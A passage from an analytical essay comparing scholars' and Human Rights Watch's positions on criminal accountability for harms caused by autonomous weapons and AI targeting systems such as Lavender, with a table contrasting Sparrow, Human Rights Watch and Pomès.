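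Bo also argues that armies mostly use AI together with people. The Israeli system Lavender, for example, marks people as potential targets for human approval, so it is a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon. According to a *+972* report that Bo quotes, one source said that staff normally spent about twenty seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, the software made an error and the staff failed to catch it, so it would be misleading to count this as only a human error or only a machine error.

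Bo mainly objects to treating the existing gap as inevitable. The gap exists partly because the law mainly criminalises intended harm, partly because governments lack the will to address unintended harm, and partly because people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable. All of this could change. Bo expects criminal law to focus more on people who fail to supervise these systems, and on which risks they could foresee and understand. Nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so this was a prediction.

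Heller and Bo could both be right. Autonomous weapons may create a gap no larger than the one soldiers create, and that gap may still be too large. But closing it risks blaming the wrong people, as Bo recognises. In some aviation cases, automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. A new offence of failing to supervise could similarly put the blame on a junior operator who has twenty seconds per target.

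Filler goes further than Bo and argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than from the technology. An army can refuse to field a weapon until it can show who is accountable for the weapon. It can also keep tamper-resistant logs of the weapon's decisions, and deny authority to commanders who cannot explain when the system is reliable. Filler opposes a ban, partly because refusing a more precise weapon can also lead to civilian deaths.

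Filler's model is the US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she slept. Navies hold captains responsible for building a crew that can sail safely without them. This shows that an institution can hold someone to account without proving a guilty mind. But losing a command is much milder than the criminal punishment Human Rights Watch wants, and it does nothing for the people on the other ship.

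An army must also be willing to discipline its own officers. Filler recognises that AI can make this harder by dividing a decision to kill into data collection, classification, scoring and approval, so that everyone involved can feel like a technician. If armies could close the gap but do not, it makes no difference to their victims that the technology was not the cause.

### Where Pomès stands

For Pomès, the comparison rests on Danet's sentence about preventing and punishing abuses.

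| | Sparrow | Human Rights Watch | Pomès |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | Yes, for weapons that make their own choices | Yes, except in rare cases such as proven deliberate misuse | Not for abuses; his view on accidents is unknown |
| Is the question moral or legal? | Moral | Mainly legal and practical | Legal, in Danet's account |
| What is the remedy? | Not using such weapons | A ban | Existing law |

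Pomès and Human Rights Watch may disagree less about the law than their opposite views on a ban suggest. Both think courts can punish someone who deliberately misuses a robot. They would clearly disagree if Pomès also thought that existing law deals adequately with accidents. Danet holds something like this view. In Theatrum Belli, he accepts that dividing liability for harm to third parties can be complicated, but he compares it to the long and uncertain lawsuits over medical errors and industrial accidents, and sees nothing in it specific to robots. There is no evidence of whether Pomès agrees.

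Pomès's claim, at least as Danet reports it, does not contradict Sparrow's either. Sparrow could accept that existing law allows a court to convict somebody and still think the conviction unfair. Pomès and Sparrow may also have different machines in mind. Danet wrote that if robots became fully autonomous, setting their own rules of conduct, their use would require a thorough overhaul of existing law and ethics. Sparrow's aircraft is close to such a machine. Danet does not specify how independent the robots in Pomès's chapter are.

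They differ most clearly over the remedy. The French debate included alternatives to a ban besides Pomès's reliance on existing law. Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *Terminator Ethics*, preferred regulating these weapons. In the 2015 book, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David proposed registering robots and tracing how they were made, to help define more clearly who is responsible for what. Pomès could accept measures like these and still hold that a ban is unnecessary.

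It is unknown whether Pomès cites Sparrow or Human Rights Watch, but his chapter opposed the organisation's call for a ban. Ryfman's *In times of remote-control war*, a review of the 2015 book, lists the four grounds for a ban that Fardeau gave in the book: robots cannot comply with humanitarian law, they lack human emotions, they make war easier, and they raise the problem of responsibility for the damage they cause.

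Pomès could have drawn on both Sparrow's 2007 article and *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's first report against killer robots, published in 2012. He was probably not responding to *Mind the Gap*, which came out in April 2015, because Ryfman's review indicates that the book was nearly finished around the beginning of that year.
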